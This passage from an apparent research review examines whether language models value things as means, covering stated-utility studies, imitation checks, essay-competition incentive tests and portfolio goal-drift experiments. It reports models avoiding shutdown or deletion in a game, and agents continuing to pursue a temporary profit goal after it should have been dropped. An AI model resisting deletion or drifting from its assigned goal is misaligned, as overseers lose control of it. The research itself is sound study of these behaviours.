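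Schulz and Scheuber propose checking for imitation before running an experiment on a model, by asking models from other developers to predict how a person would respond. If the predictions match the results, the experiment can't show whether the model shares a process with people or is continuing human text. They tried this on an experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. Researchers could apply the same check to the instrumentality test by asking other developers' models for a typical person's utilities for the four states.

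Another result from Mazeika and colleagues fits the imitation explanation. When models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to 60 months later, hyperbolic discounting described the choices of more capable models better. People also tend to discount hyperbolically. Such discounting can make an agent abandon its plans, as the gym-goer did, so we would not expect it from an agent with a single fixed end.

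The instrumentality test also can't be used to identify a model's final ends. Promotion is a final state in the example because the process stops there, but most people want a promotion partly for the money or status. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models choose instrumental goals because those goals look like plausible intermediate steps, rather than deriving them from an overall utility function.

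### Do stated utilities affect what models do?

Researchers have confirmed the finding that coherence rises with capability, but not yet the finding about means. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their preferences. They also tended more to choose the shorter version when a task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. But the experiment wasn't designed to show whether a model values a task as a means.

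In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) come closer to testing that. They first estimated the utilities of seven models for outcomes such as saving people of a certain nationality from a fatal illness. The estimates predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Better writing was therefore a means to that outcome. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

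| Change in the instructions | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A high-utility outcome instead of a low-utility one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort added | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and larger differences in utility didn't help. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. The plea for effort did improve it, which shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but then it is surprising that harmful outcomes made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse work may have been a trained reaction. They did not test the most capable models available.

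Two other papers support this. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict their choices in the last round of several games, where there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions differed from the models' actual choices, most consistently in how much money the models made for themselves. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models about other people's preferences. If someone would pay 30 for one item and 20 for another, they should pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers did not fit this pattern, and no single utility function could reproduce them.

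The last round of a game is also a good time to test whether an agent values something as a means, because anything useful only for later rounds is then worth nothing. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models choices between scoring well and avoiding threats such as being shut down or deleted. A model that avoided deletion only to keep playing should have cared less about it when told that the game was ending. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more averse to deletion, and Claude models chose the threatened option less often. This suggests that avoiding deletion was not just a means to a higher score, but it may not have been an end either, since training could have taught the models to avoid deletion whatever the circumstances.

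### Keeping a means after it has done its job

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave models a means to a goal and then made the means unnecessary. Each model managed a simulated share portfolio and was told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. As a step towards that goal, it was first to pursue profit until it reached a set target. It was then supposed to buy low-emission shares and sell the others.

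All four models drifted further from their original goal after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, each representing three months of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always went back to buying the right shares, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few of the wrong shares. Models were generally worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

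Habit seems to explain this better than a means becoming an end. When Arike and colleagues replaced a model's earlier responses with meaningless text, the model drifted more as the amount of this text increased. This is some evidence that it was copying its own past behaviour, though they call it only suggestive. In a version where messages from stakeholders also urged the models to pursue profit, GPT-4o mini usually said at the end that profit was at least part of its goal, which could mean that profit had become an end for it or that it was still copying.

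These models are now old, but a follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), tested newer ones. They consistently recognised when the temporary goal had ended, but most still failed to follow the new one perfectly. After 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped drifting within the next ten. Evidently, a model can recognise that a means is no longer needed and still not give it up.

### Comparing the evidence

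If an agent has fixed ends and works out the value of every means from them, it should act differently whenever it knows that its ends, or what leads to them, have changed.

| Test | What changes | What researchers observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | The worth of an outcome | Whether the agent still works for it | An agent that continues may have a habit, a new end or poor knowledge of what its action leads to |
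| Two-step task | Estimates of what a later choice will pay | The next first choice | Some habits look like planning |
| Instrumentality test | Nothing | Stated preferences | Models may be imitating people |

Devaluation experiments give the clearest evidence that some agents value means as means, because experimenters make the end less valuable and then observe what the agent does. Rats and people pass this test in some conditions but not in others, so the description fits some of their actions better than others. Language models' stated utilities fit the description well, but the instrumentality test doesn't involve changing an end to see whether the value of the means changes too. Researchers have found a poorer fit when they looked at what models do.

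Schulz and Scheuber have designed, but not yet run, a devaluation test for language-model agents. Researchers would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. They would then make the reward worthless and see whether each copy still responded when it got no feedback. A third copy would only read a description of the training. If it behaved like the trained copies, the result could come from reading alone.

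If an agent kept working for a worthless reward, the researchers would check whether it knew which response earned which reward. Where possible, they would also disable the part of the network that links cues directly to responses. If the agent then stopped, a habit had been overriding what it knew.
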